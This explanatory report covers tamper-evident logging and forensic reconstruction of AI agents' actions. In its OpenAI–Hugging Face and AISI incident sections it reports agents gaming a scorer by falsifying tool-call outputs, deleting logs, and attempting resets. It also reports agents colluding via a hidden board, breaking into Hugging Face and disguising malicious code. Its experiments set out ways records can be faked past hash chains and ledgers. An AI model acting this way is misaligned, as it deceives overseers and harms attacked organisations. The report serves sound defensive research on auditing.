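The owner supplies a consistency proof consisting of h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor uses these hashes to compute both checkpoints. If both match, the first six entries are identical in the two versions, and the owner has only added to the log. If someone had replaced the launch entry between the two checkpoints, h56 would have changed, and no single set of hashes would produce both. In *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, the example proof for a log that grows from seven entries to 13 needs six hashes. For a million entries the maximum is about 60 hashes, or just under 2 kB.

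A dishonest owner could still fork the log, keeping one version with the launch entry to show the accuser and another without it to show a regulator. Each version has its own checkpoints and valid proofs, so neither looks wrong by itself. The people who receive checkpoints have to compare them to expose the fork. Crosby and Wallach require anyone who adds an entry to pass the new checkpoint to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. If the owner knows that nobody will ever check a checkpoint, it can change the entries that only that checkpoint covers.

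Crosby and Wallach also designed a way to prove that a search result leaves nothing out. The software that adds a launch entry flags it. Every hash above that entry in the tree gets the same flag, and the tree's hashes cover the flags. If entry 6 is the only launch, then h56, h5678 and the root have flags, while h5, h78 and h1234, the three hashes in the earlier proof, do not. That proof therefore also shows that the log contains no other flagged launch. If the root has no flag, the log contains no flagged launches. This could help a defendant who relies on the absence of an entry, but only if the software flagged every launch correctly.

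The 2009 prototype added 1,750 syslog messages a second on one processor core, so the 20 lines a second in the example would be a light load.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these methods in a recorder for AI agents. The recorder sits between the agent and its tools and creates a record of each tool call. The record covers:

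- the action the model proposed;
- the policy checks and any human approval;
- the command that actually ran and its effects;
- the data, environment and code versions involved;
- any other agent that delegated the task.

The difference between the proposed action and the command that ran could matter in a dispute over who started a server. The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design.

The recorder first converts each record into a fixed binary format, so that the same content always gives the same hash. It then links the records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, which in most of the tests contained 100 records. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, the recorder links the batches with:

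Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Finally, it publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The blockchain stores the 32-byte value and a link to the previous one, but none of the records.

In tests with simulated tool calls, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds per record. Plain JSON logging took 20 microseconds in the same test, so the full system added about 28 microseconds, not the 48 that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe as added delay. Each record took up 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder builds a tree and signs a transaction at the end of every batch. An agent's tool calls usually take much longer than that. The team also replayed five real sessions of a coding agent, but these contained only 38 events.

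The team then tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten different positions:

| Change | Detected with hash chain only | With Merkle trees added | With public checkpoints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last record because no later record contained its hash. A hash chain exposes an edit only if the later hashes are left unchanged, so the results in the first two rows apply only to an attacker who doesn't recompute them. An agent with root could rebuild the chain and the trees. That would create a fork, and only the public checkpoints revealed forks.

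The time before a record is safe depends on how often the agent makes tool calls. A batch of 100 fills in 100 seconds at one call a second, but takes 50 minutes at one call every 30 seconds. At the slower rate, if the command that launched the server at 02:10 was the first in its batch, the recorder wouldn't publish the checkpoint until about 03:00, well after the agent became root. With batches of ten, it would publish at about 02:15.

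Smaller batches cost more because each one needs its own transaction. On a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 records with batches of 100, and $22.95 with batches of ten. On Ethereum itself, the same number of records would cost $6,885 with batches of 100. These figures depend on the transaction fees and currency price they assumed.

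Many disputes don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. Two organisations that agree in advance on a trusted third party can use its log or timestamping service instead. The team compared these alternatives but didn't test them. A public checkpoint is most useful when the parties never made such an agreement. A checkpoint can't restore a lost record, so the operator still needs a copy of the log somewhere safe.

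### Records the host never sent

In February 2026, staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought public comment on how to make agents log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" (Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). This was one of a list of questions and set no requirement. A later review, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cites the NIST document as observing that companies' audit systems were not designed for agents that delegate to one another, but the document contains no such observation.

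In October 2026, NIST published ten design principles for agent identity systems. They call for a tamper-evident record of an agent's actions that the agent cannot change, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledged that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles.

A log with append-only storage and independently held checkpoints could still lack a record of the agent launching a server. Write-once storage, hash chains and Merkle trees preserve only what the host sends them, whether or not it is true or complete. In one experiment, false records passed a hash-chain check. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system, which guarantees the integrity of recorded events, "not that all events reach the recorder." If the agent starts a server without going through the recorder,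 no record of the launch exists. The links between batches can reveal a missing batch, but not an event that the recorder left out of a batch.

This objection is much stronger for records from after 02:37, when the agent had root, than for earlier ones. If the launch entry and journald's details about its sender were in locked storage by 02:15, or covered by a checkpoint that someone else held by then, the agent's later root access gives no reason to doubt them. A valid proof for a 03:00 entry would show only that the host had sent it.

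Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder's gateway in a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected processor area that Custos used for signing logs. The processor could then prove to an outsider that the gateway was running unmodified code. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built this version.

Investigators can also look for independent records of the same events, kept by a system outside the suspect's control. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends relying on logs from the systems an agent contacts and treating the agent's own account as a claim. If the agent in the example copied the restricted weights from a separate storage server, that server may have logged the download. Its log could show that the weights reached `gpu-07`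 before 02:10 even if `gpu-07` sent no records, but it would not show that anyone loaded them.

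## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: agents that tried to alter their records

Researchers staged most of the log tampering described so far. In July 2026, however, agents in an OpenAI test tried to alter the records of their own actions without any human asking them to. The fullest account of those records is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do and how they behave.

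On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. From 8 July, about 1,200 of them left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents also used this server to reach the internet, where they found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

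The investigators did not report that any agent had launched a copied model. But they examined the agents' records closely enough to tell which ones the agents had altered and which were incomplete for other reasons.

### What the investigators had

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, although OpenAI let them use its models for free. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the removals marked in the text.

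The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's commands, their outputs and the model's written reasoning. They also had a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The package server stored the board separately from the transcripts, so investigators could check one against the other.

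The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. On the first two visits, they had at most 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript that mentioned the board and gave them a set of 1,196, some of which they already had. The investigators discovered only then that some transcripts contained falsified tool calls. They would have missed this if the work had ended after the two days first planned.

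### Why the agents wanted to change their records

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve secret data called a flag. Some tasks are probably impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 in OpenAI's tests. Agents with impossible tasks soon worked out how to compute the flag without attacking anything, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. So they looked for ways to make a transcript show a legitimate attack, or to remove the evidence that they had already seen the flag.

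As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could simply have submitted the computed flag and passed.

At least 20% of the agents in the set clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%. In every case METR saw, the agent wanted to deceive the scorer, not a person. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The clearest attempts to mislead people targeted the companies under attack. One agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and described it as temporary network diagnostics.

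Unlike in the tests by Pirch and colleagues, the agents started the tampering themselves and assigned parts of the work to one another. The incident is therefore much better evidence than those tests that an agent may tamper with its records unprompted. But the agents did it to get a passing score, so the incident is weaker evidence about whether an agent would falsify records to hide a server from investigators.

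### Logs inside the containers

Each agent worked in a container, where it could find log files of its own actions. METR found that agents often edited these files, and some deleted them. This did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a different mechanism wrote those.

The agents usually understood that the local files were not the ones that mattered. The transcript of one agent that wanted to delete its files preserved its reasoning: "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps."

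The container's files alone would have given an investigator a much less reliable record, like the simple logs that Pirch and colleagues found on most agents.

### Falsified tool calls

For each tool call, such as a shell command, the transcript contains the model's request and the result. Between 9 and 11 July, agents developed ways to make a transcript show a false output or a different command from the one that ran.

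METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the set. All the cases it saw were small, easily recognised tests. In one, a command that should have printed `REAL` appears with the output `SPOOFTEST`. The investigators looked for transcripts in which an agent had falsified many tool calls to achieve something larger, and found none.

The false result was already there when the recorder wrote the transcript, so the agents did not have to edit a stored copy. A syslog collector that stores whatever a compromised host sends has the same weakness. In the 02:10 example, such a transcript could show a harmless command at the moment the host started an inference server. A kernel audit record that left the host before the agent became root would still name the program that really ran.

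The falsification left some traces. An agent first had to take preparatory steps, which its transcript recorded, and agents often discussed the results in their reasoning. METR searched for attempts to manipulate the reasoning itself and found none. A transcript is therefore more reliable up to the first preparatory step than after it.

The figure of 96 is a minimum, because METR's automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the message board. A careful falsification would also be harder to find than a test. METR thinks extensive hidden tampering is unlikely because it would expect to see some attempts of intermediate size too. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that agents would move gradually from small tests to serious use. METR also saw no messages in which agents claimed to have succeeded at such extensive tampering, although it did not search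 for them thoroughly.

The 7% figure covers only agents that used the message board, where others had posted ready-made tools for falsifying tool calls, so it is not a general rate for AI agents. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board, and they may have tampered less often.

### Attempts to change earlier entries

A falsified tool call affects only what the recorder writes from then on, so it did not help an agent whose transcript already showed that it had seen the flag. Such agents looked for ways to change or remove earlier entries. METR examined the period up to 13 July and found no case in which an agent succeeded.

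METR could not rule out that an agent had succeeded in altering its records, partly because one method could have erased the evidence that it worked. Containers sometimes reset, which wiped the agent's recent activity from its transcript, and some agents tried to cause resets deliberately. METR is fairly confident that none succeeded, because agents on the board put a lot of effort into causing resets and repeatedly failed. However, there was weak evidence that some resets were a side effect of agents' experiments with falsified tool calls. Agents also gained more access to OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July, and METR did not have the transcripts from that later activity.

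OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet METR found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, but OpenAI does not identify that log. METR guesses that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones METR had. METR's finding is better evidence about these transcripts than OpenAI's statement, because METR gives a count and describes individual cases.

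### How complete the transcripts were

METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, excluding shared files, to estimate how much was missing. An AI model searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only the agent that had probably written the message. It could not find an author for the last one.

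METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. If investigators can trace 93 messages in a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages is probably between about 86% and 97%.

The same test had already exposed a serious gap in the transcripts. On the second visit, the investigators searched their 285 transcripts for the writers of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages, traced 25% of them and estimated that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then offered the investigators the larger set of transcripts.

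This test was possible only because the board was a separate record of the same events. The test cannot detect an agent that launched a server without mentioning it on the board. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere, for example in files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board contains at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the package server.

Container resets account for part of the missing activity. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state and removed its recent actions from the transcript, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that later saw them and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. METR estimated, using a separate method, that resets had removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

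Some transcripts also ended too early. METR found one message that an agent posted 30 minutes after its transcript ended, and another posted two hours after. A third came about three and a half hours after, from a background program that an agent had started. In the 02:10 example, a transcript that stopped at 02:05 would not prove that the agent launched nothing at 02:10. A server could also keep running long after the transcript of the agent that started it had ended.

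The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent saw the current time, such as in the output of a command. It tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the method is probably less accurate where they are sparse than the test suggests. In most places the estimates would be good enough to tell whether an action happened before or after an agent became root 27 minutes later, but they might not be near the start or end of a transcript.

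### Administrator access before the board was copied

The copy of the message board has a different weakness. Agents had administrator access to the package server almost a week before OpenAI made the copy:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents obtain administrator access to the package server |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert |
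| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents become root on a machine that runs the server |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the board |

A copy of the board made on 20 July does not by itself establish what the board contained on 12 July. A launch entry that stayed on the host after 02:37 has the same limitation.

METR found that agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but it did not see one succeed. It also saw little reason for them to do so, and considers it unlikely that they changed the board materially. However, it could not check what they did on 19 July, because it had no transcripts of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The sample of 100 messages cannot reveal deletions, because METR drew it from the messages still on the board. To find deletions, investigators would have to check whether each message that the transcripts show an agent successfully posting is still there.

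The board did not verify who had written a message either. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another. Agents then began to sign some messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Many messages were unsigned, and the name alone is weak evidence of who wrote them, so investigators need a matching action in a transcript.

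### How OpenAI reconstructed the events

OpenAI does not list all the logs it used. Its timeline starts on 20 April. It gives the time of most events to the minute, and some entries include a server's response code or a request logged by OpenAI's web cache, so at least some request logs seem to have survived.

Request logs and transcripts can lead to different dates for the same event. The agents used folder names on the package server as messages. OpenAI dates the first such message to 16:01 on 8 July, about seven hours before METR's start time for the main board. This may be because the agent that started the board spent about seven hours creating test folders before it used one to ask for help. A request log can show when an agent created a folder, but the transcript is better evidence of what the agent meant by it.

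OpenAI had already replaced the package server once. Heavy use by agents made it fail on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI took it offline and preserved its storage. The replacement started empty on 6 July, and METR reports that the switch erased the earlier messages from the live board. METR saw none of the old board's activity from 26 June to 6 July and only one transcript from before the switch. OpenAI's timeline includes a message from 12 May, so OpenAI must have had some record of the old board, perhaps from the preserved storage.

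Other evidence may have been lost on 19 July. At 17:11, someone deleted pods and storage volumes that agents had created in OpenAI's systems. Deleting a pod normally deletes its container logs too. The deletion happened 26 minutes before OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs, and OpenAI does not identify who did it.

Agents had also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool at 14:43 that day, more than two and a half hours after the alert that led to the discovery. The credentials might have let the agents interfere with the tool's later records, but OpenAI does not report that the agents used them.

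Records from outside OpenAI helped establish the connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after detecting the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Agents had broken into both companies, but falsifying both sets of records consistently would have been much harder than altering one. METR adds that Hugging Face reports cutting off the attackers on 13 July, which matches transcripts in which agents found their credentials no longer worked.

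### The investigators' reliance on AI analysts

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many contained millions of tokens. So the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages.

METR reports that one analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. One summarised the malicious code submitted to Hugging Face as network diagnostics without making clear that this description was deceptive. METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but it is not confident that it would have detected a lie.

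The finding that agents falsified some records is fairly secure, because people can check each falsified tool call by reading that part of the transcript. The investigators' failure to find a successful edit of earlier entries, or a large falsification, is weaker evidence that none occurred, because an AI analyst may have overlooked one. METR's first automated search for deception overlooked the falsified tool calls.

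### How the UK's AI Security Institute detected a similar incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own tests nine days after OpenAI's alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July from a test system that was sending data out through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the monitoring alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

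OpenAI took longer than AISI. Its alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and its staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. The two cases are not fully comparable, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated searches of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts. It found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. When someone publicly challenged one agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to make it look harmless. AISI reports no changes to the transcripts themselves, so its staff could use them to establish what the agent had done before the edit.

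AISI's alert did not depend on a log that the agent could edit. Tor can hide the origin of traffic from the site that receives it, but AISI could see data leaving its own network. But its monitoring was not designed to watch agents during a test, and the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert.

AISI's incident did not involve a proven launch of a copied model either. Monitoring of outbound traffic exposed the incident, but it could easily miss such a launch, because an inference server that answers requests only from its own host doesn't need to send anything to the internet. This monitoring would be more useful if the agent copied the weights to an outside machine, or if people elsewhere used the server.

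## An experiment with altered agent records

METR could check OpenAI's transcripts against the message board because the two were separate records of the same events. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison in a controlled experiment. They falsified coding agents' records in known ways and measured how often a hash chain, a reader and an independent log exposed the changes.

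The experiment used five open-source harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. The agents had to fix fourteen software faults. The team recreated eight from production incidents and took six from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. Each harness tried every task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a total of 140 runs per model. Three of the harnesses also tried every task twice with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which added 84 runs. Each run could last at most seven minutes.

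### Sixteen frameworks without a checkable record

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including the five harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None had an append-only log that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written itself. Three had audit logs that met part of this standard, but an outsider would still have to trust the program that wrote them. Fourteen either kept no lasting session record or rewrote or deleted theirs in normal operation.

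Claude Sonnet 5 scored the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for every score. A DeepSeek model repeated the work and also found no framework that met the standard. Human reviewers mostly checked other properties, and agreed with Claude on 26 of 33 scores, just under the 80% agreement the team had required in advance. The finding therefore depends mainly on two AI models' reading of the code. It also doesn't cover products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

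### A hash chain over a false record

The team modified aider to falsify its own record during 28 runs. In 14 of them, aider left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and that they all passed.

A hash chain over aider's record verified on all 28 runs because nobody changed the record after aider wrote it. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed records of what agents were allowed to do, notes that signatures also cannot recover details the recorder omitted.

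### How well readers detected alterations

For a larger test, a script altered copies of the records from the Claude runs. It deleted an entry in 46 copies, rewrote an entry in 28 and inserted a false entry in 41. Three AI models read the altered and unaltered copies in separate sessions. Twenty people also judged the copies, giving three verdicts on each, and the majority verdict counted.

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the team's counts. They give the factor by which a reader's verdict should change the odds that a record was altered.

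| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds | Effect of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | × 9.3 | × 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | × 2.4 | × 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | × 2.0 | × 0.25 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | × 3.8 | × 0.70 |

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 20% chance that a transcript is false. If Claude flags it, the probability rises to about 70%. If Claude finds nothing wrong, it falls only to about 12%. A reader's failure to notice a problem is therefore weak evidence that a record is accurate.

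Gemini found the most alterations, but it tended to call any record altered. It flagged 18 of the 20 unaltered SWE-agent records, partly because the team had replaced repeated text in them with placeholders. Claude might have noticed cruder alterations more easily, because the team had revised the script that made them until another session of Claude could not reliably pick out the altered copy from a pair.

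Claude's answers also depended on the question. When the team asked what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the invented paragraph, Claude quoted the paragraph as the agent's report every time. When the team asked whether the record was faithful, Claude identified the paragraph in all 14. But it also called five of 13 honest records unfaithful, and it objected to seven of the 14 records with a missing reply, a rate not much higher than for the honest ones. Missing replies may be harder to detect because they can leave nothing for a reader to question, whereas an invented claim can look suspicious because no test output supports it.

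The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the software. Claude named the right fault in 91% of the Claude runs. But only 22% of the passages it cited came from material the harness had not written, all of it in two files the team had added. An accurate account of a run can therefore rest mostly on records the harness wrote.

### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues then used a second writer, a recorder outside the suspect's control that independently logs the same events. It kept a log, which they call a ledger, at two points. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and the sandbox around the agent logged every program start and file change.

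The comparison divides the harness's record into individual messages, commands and command outputs, and looks for each one in the ledger. If L is the set of items in the ledger and R the set in the harness's record, the differences are:

- L − R: items in the ledger that the record lacks, which the harness omitted
- R − L: items in the record that the ledger lacks, which the harness fabricated

The original wording of a rewritten message normally appears in L − R and its new wording in R − L. In the aider test, L − R contained the missing replies and R − L the invented paragraphs, so the comparison found all 28 falsehoods that the hash chain had missed.

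The method needs exceptions for text that a harness legitimately records without sending it to the model. For example, the output of an agent's last command may never go back to the model, so the proxy has no copy. If the rules for these exceptions are too loose, a harness can use them to hide false entries, but if they are too strict, genuine records fail the check.

The team tested the comparison on several sets of records:

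| Records | Alterations found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, falsified during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | No fair measure, because the check could also see the honest copy |
| DeepSeek runs, held out when writing the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exceptions; 37 of 115 with those named in advance |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

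The GPT-5.5 result is the strongest because the team could not adjust the rules after seeing the records. Zero false alarms in 84 records is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatched records, since the check flagged all 199 honest records when the team compared them with the ledger of a run on a different task.

The team later ran the two remaining harnesses, cline and opencode, under the same rules. The comparison found 52 of 56 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 56 honest records. The 52 include eight omissions from opencode. The planned script found only three of these, and the comparison found the other five after the team corrected how it decoded opencode's database.

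### Omissions that nobody planned

The comparison also found omissions in records that nobody had altered. When GPT-5.5 sent several commands at once, SWE-agent rejected them, prompted the model to try again, and left the rejected commands out of its saved record. It did the same with some commands that contained a setting it did not accept. The records were missing 37 of the model's 412 commands, across 19 of 28 runs. The comparison's fixed thresholds flagged 15 of those 19 runs. Dai and colleagues do not count these as false alarms because the commands really were missing.

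SWE-agent also dropped commands on 12 of its 28 runs with DeepSeek's model, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In a dispute over a launch, the same fault could hide the fact that an agent tried to start a server and the harness refused to run the command. A command's absence from a transcript therefore doesn't prove tampering, nor does it prove that the model never sent the command.

### False entries that a ledger can miss

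To test the comparison against a deliberate attack, the team gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exceptions and the ledger's contents, then asked it to add a false entry to each of 100 records without being caught. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new text. It missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only whether the sentence was in the ledger, not how often.

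*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a similar two-way test that avoids this gap. The test compares a log of executed actions with the changes that occurred, and requires each action to appear the same number of times in both. Dai and colleagues also added counting to their check. After one repair, the check caught all 50 attempts in the attacker's second round, but it wrongly flagged two of 21 honest cline records.

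A harness can also give the model the same false information that it puts in the record. The team altered mini-SWE-agent so that it changed failed test results into passes before the model received them. The proxy then logged the false results, so comparing the messages revealed no mismatch. But the sandbox had recorded each test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. These codes revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 runs without falsified results.

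The ledger is only as trustworthy as the people and systems that control it. Dai and colleagues assumed that the operator was honest and that the harness could neither write to the ledger nor bypass the proxy. They enforced these limits on the harness in the GPT-5.5 runs but not in the Claude and DeepSeek runs. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they also obtained OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls, which an operator who rewrote the ledger could not have changed. The copies matched the ledger exactly. For the later runs with cline and opencode, OpenAI returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

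Every test used short programming tasks and a single operator, and the researchers falsified the records themselves. The experiment therefore measures whether particular changes can be detected, but gives no evidence about how often agents tamper with their records or how skilfully they would do it.

### From agent transcripts to host logs

The hash-chain result applies directly to a host, because journald's seals have the same limit. But the tests behind the figure of 64 out of 66 compared two copies of text that passed between a harness and a model, which should be identical, so that figure does not apply to host logs. A journal entry and a storage server's log of the same launch have no text in common, so investigators have to match them by time, account, file and volume of data. False matches and false alarms are both more likely, because clocks differ and several jobs may run at once.

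The team's sandbox logged every program start, but the harnesses' records had no matching entries, so the two-way comparison left program starts out. The exit-code test is the closest equivalent to checking a host log, and it covered only 11 false results.

A log of model traffic can also miss a launch. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for signed records of agents' work, notes that each way of attaching a recorder captures "only the calls that reach it". If an agent wrote a program at 01:50 that started the server at 02:10, the proxy might have recorded the command that created the program but nothing at the time of the launch. A recorder on the host could capture the launch itself, but from 02:37 the agent could alter that recorder and its stored records. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness never had access that would let it alter the ledger.

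### Recorders that could act as second writer for a launch

Several systems outside an inference host may have recorded parts of the 02:10 launch anyway. The model provider is one if the agent itself runs on a commercial model, because the provider's stored calls may contain the command that started the server. Others depend on how the host is set up:

| Recorder | What it could record | What it could miss |
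|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | When the virtual machine started, which GPUs it had, and its disk and network activity | Which program ran inside the machine |
| Network gateway | The time, addresses and volume of each connection | Weights already on the host, and a server that answers only local requests |
| GPU scheduler, which assigns GPUs to jobs | Who requested a GPU, when, and for which job | A server started directly on the host, without a job |
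| Storage service | Which account read the weights, when, and how much it read | A load from a copy already on the host |

None of these recorders would identify a launch on its own, but several together could support or contradict a launch entry. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, and copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes at least 112 seconds. If the storage service logged a read of 140 GB that ended at 02:08 and the gateway logged a transfer of the same size to `gpu-07`, the weights almost certainly reached the host just before the alleged launch. If the host's journal has a launch entry but no other system recorded the weights reaching the host, investigators should first rule out an older copy on the host's disk, then consider whether a script printed the entry.

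If a GPU is busy when the scheduler has assigned it no job, a program may have been started outside the scheduler. An assigned job with no GPU activity suggests that the server failed or never ran. But schedulers often get their data on GPU activity from a small program on the host, and anyone with root access to the host can falsify that data. The scheduler's log of the jobs it assigned is more reliable.

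The same problem affects the GPU's built-in measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a classifier correctly identified 98–100% of unfamiliar workloads on data-centre machines with several GPUs. This result assumes that nobody can tamper with the measurements, and it covers model training, not the launch of an inference server. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current GPUs provide few trustworthy measurements and that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualise them.

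A separate electricity meter avoids this weakness. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies an inspector-owned probe on the power supply of a GPU that the operator fully controls. An agent with root could change how much power the GPU used, but could not edit the probe's past readings. Those readings might show that an idle GPU became busy at 02:10. The change could be hard to see if the GPU was already serving another model, and power use alone would not show whose weights were running.

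Network monitoring is probably the easiest of these to add. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it standard practice and argues that OpenAI's sandboxes should have had it, along with logs that the agents could not write to. But a gateway's records are independent of the host's only if the agent cannot administer the gateway from the host. The same applies to the hypervisor, the scheduler and the storage service. If one administrator's password works on all four systems and the agent finds it on `gpu-07`, matching records from those systems no longer count as independent evidence, except for copies sent elsewhere before the agent could have used the password.

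## Preserving the records of a host under suspicion

The evidence on `gpu-07` is still changing when investigators reach the machine at 09:00. Log rotation may be about to delete the launch entry, the copied server may exist only as a running process, and a program the agent left behind may still have root access. The investigators can prevent further losses and document that they changed as little as possible, but they can't undo what the agent did after 02:37.

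Two guides contain most of the standard procedure. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227), Brezinski and Killalea (2002) told system administrators to start with the evidence that disappears fastest and to leave analysis until they have collected everything. Kent, Chevalier and colleagues (2006) wrote more detailed advice for NIST in *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*. Both guides are older than Docker, so they need some adapting to an inference host. This section assumes that `gpu-07` is a virtual machine and that the agent can't administer its hypervisor.

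### Stopping the host without shutting it down

The safest first step is to pause `gpu-07` from the hypervisor. This keeps the machine's memory intact and stops everything running on it at the same moment, including the agent's programs and log rotation. Investigators can then disconnect the machine from the network and disable the agent's credentials.

Disconnecting the network before pausing the host's programs is riskier than pausing them first. Brezinski and Killalea warn about "deadman switches", programs that wipe evidence when the machine loses its connection, and a paused program can't do this.

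Ending the agent's shell session isn't enough, because a background program can keep running for hours afterwards, as METR found in OpenAI's test. The agent may also have found passwords for accounts on other machines, including the collector. Investigators should disable those accounts rather than delete them, because deletion can erase their history.

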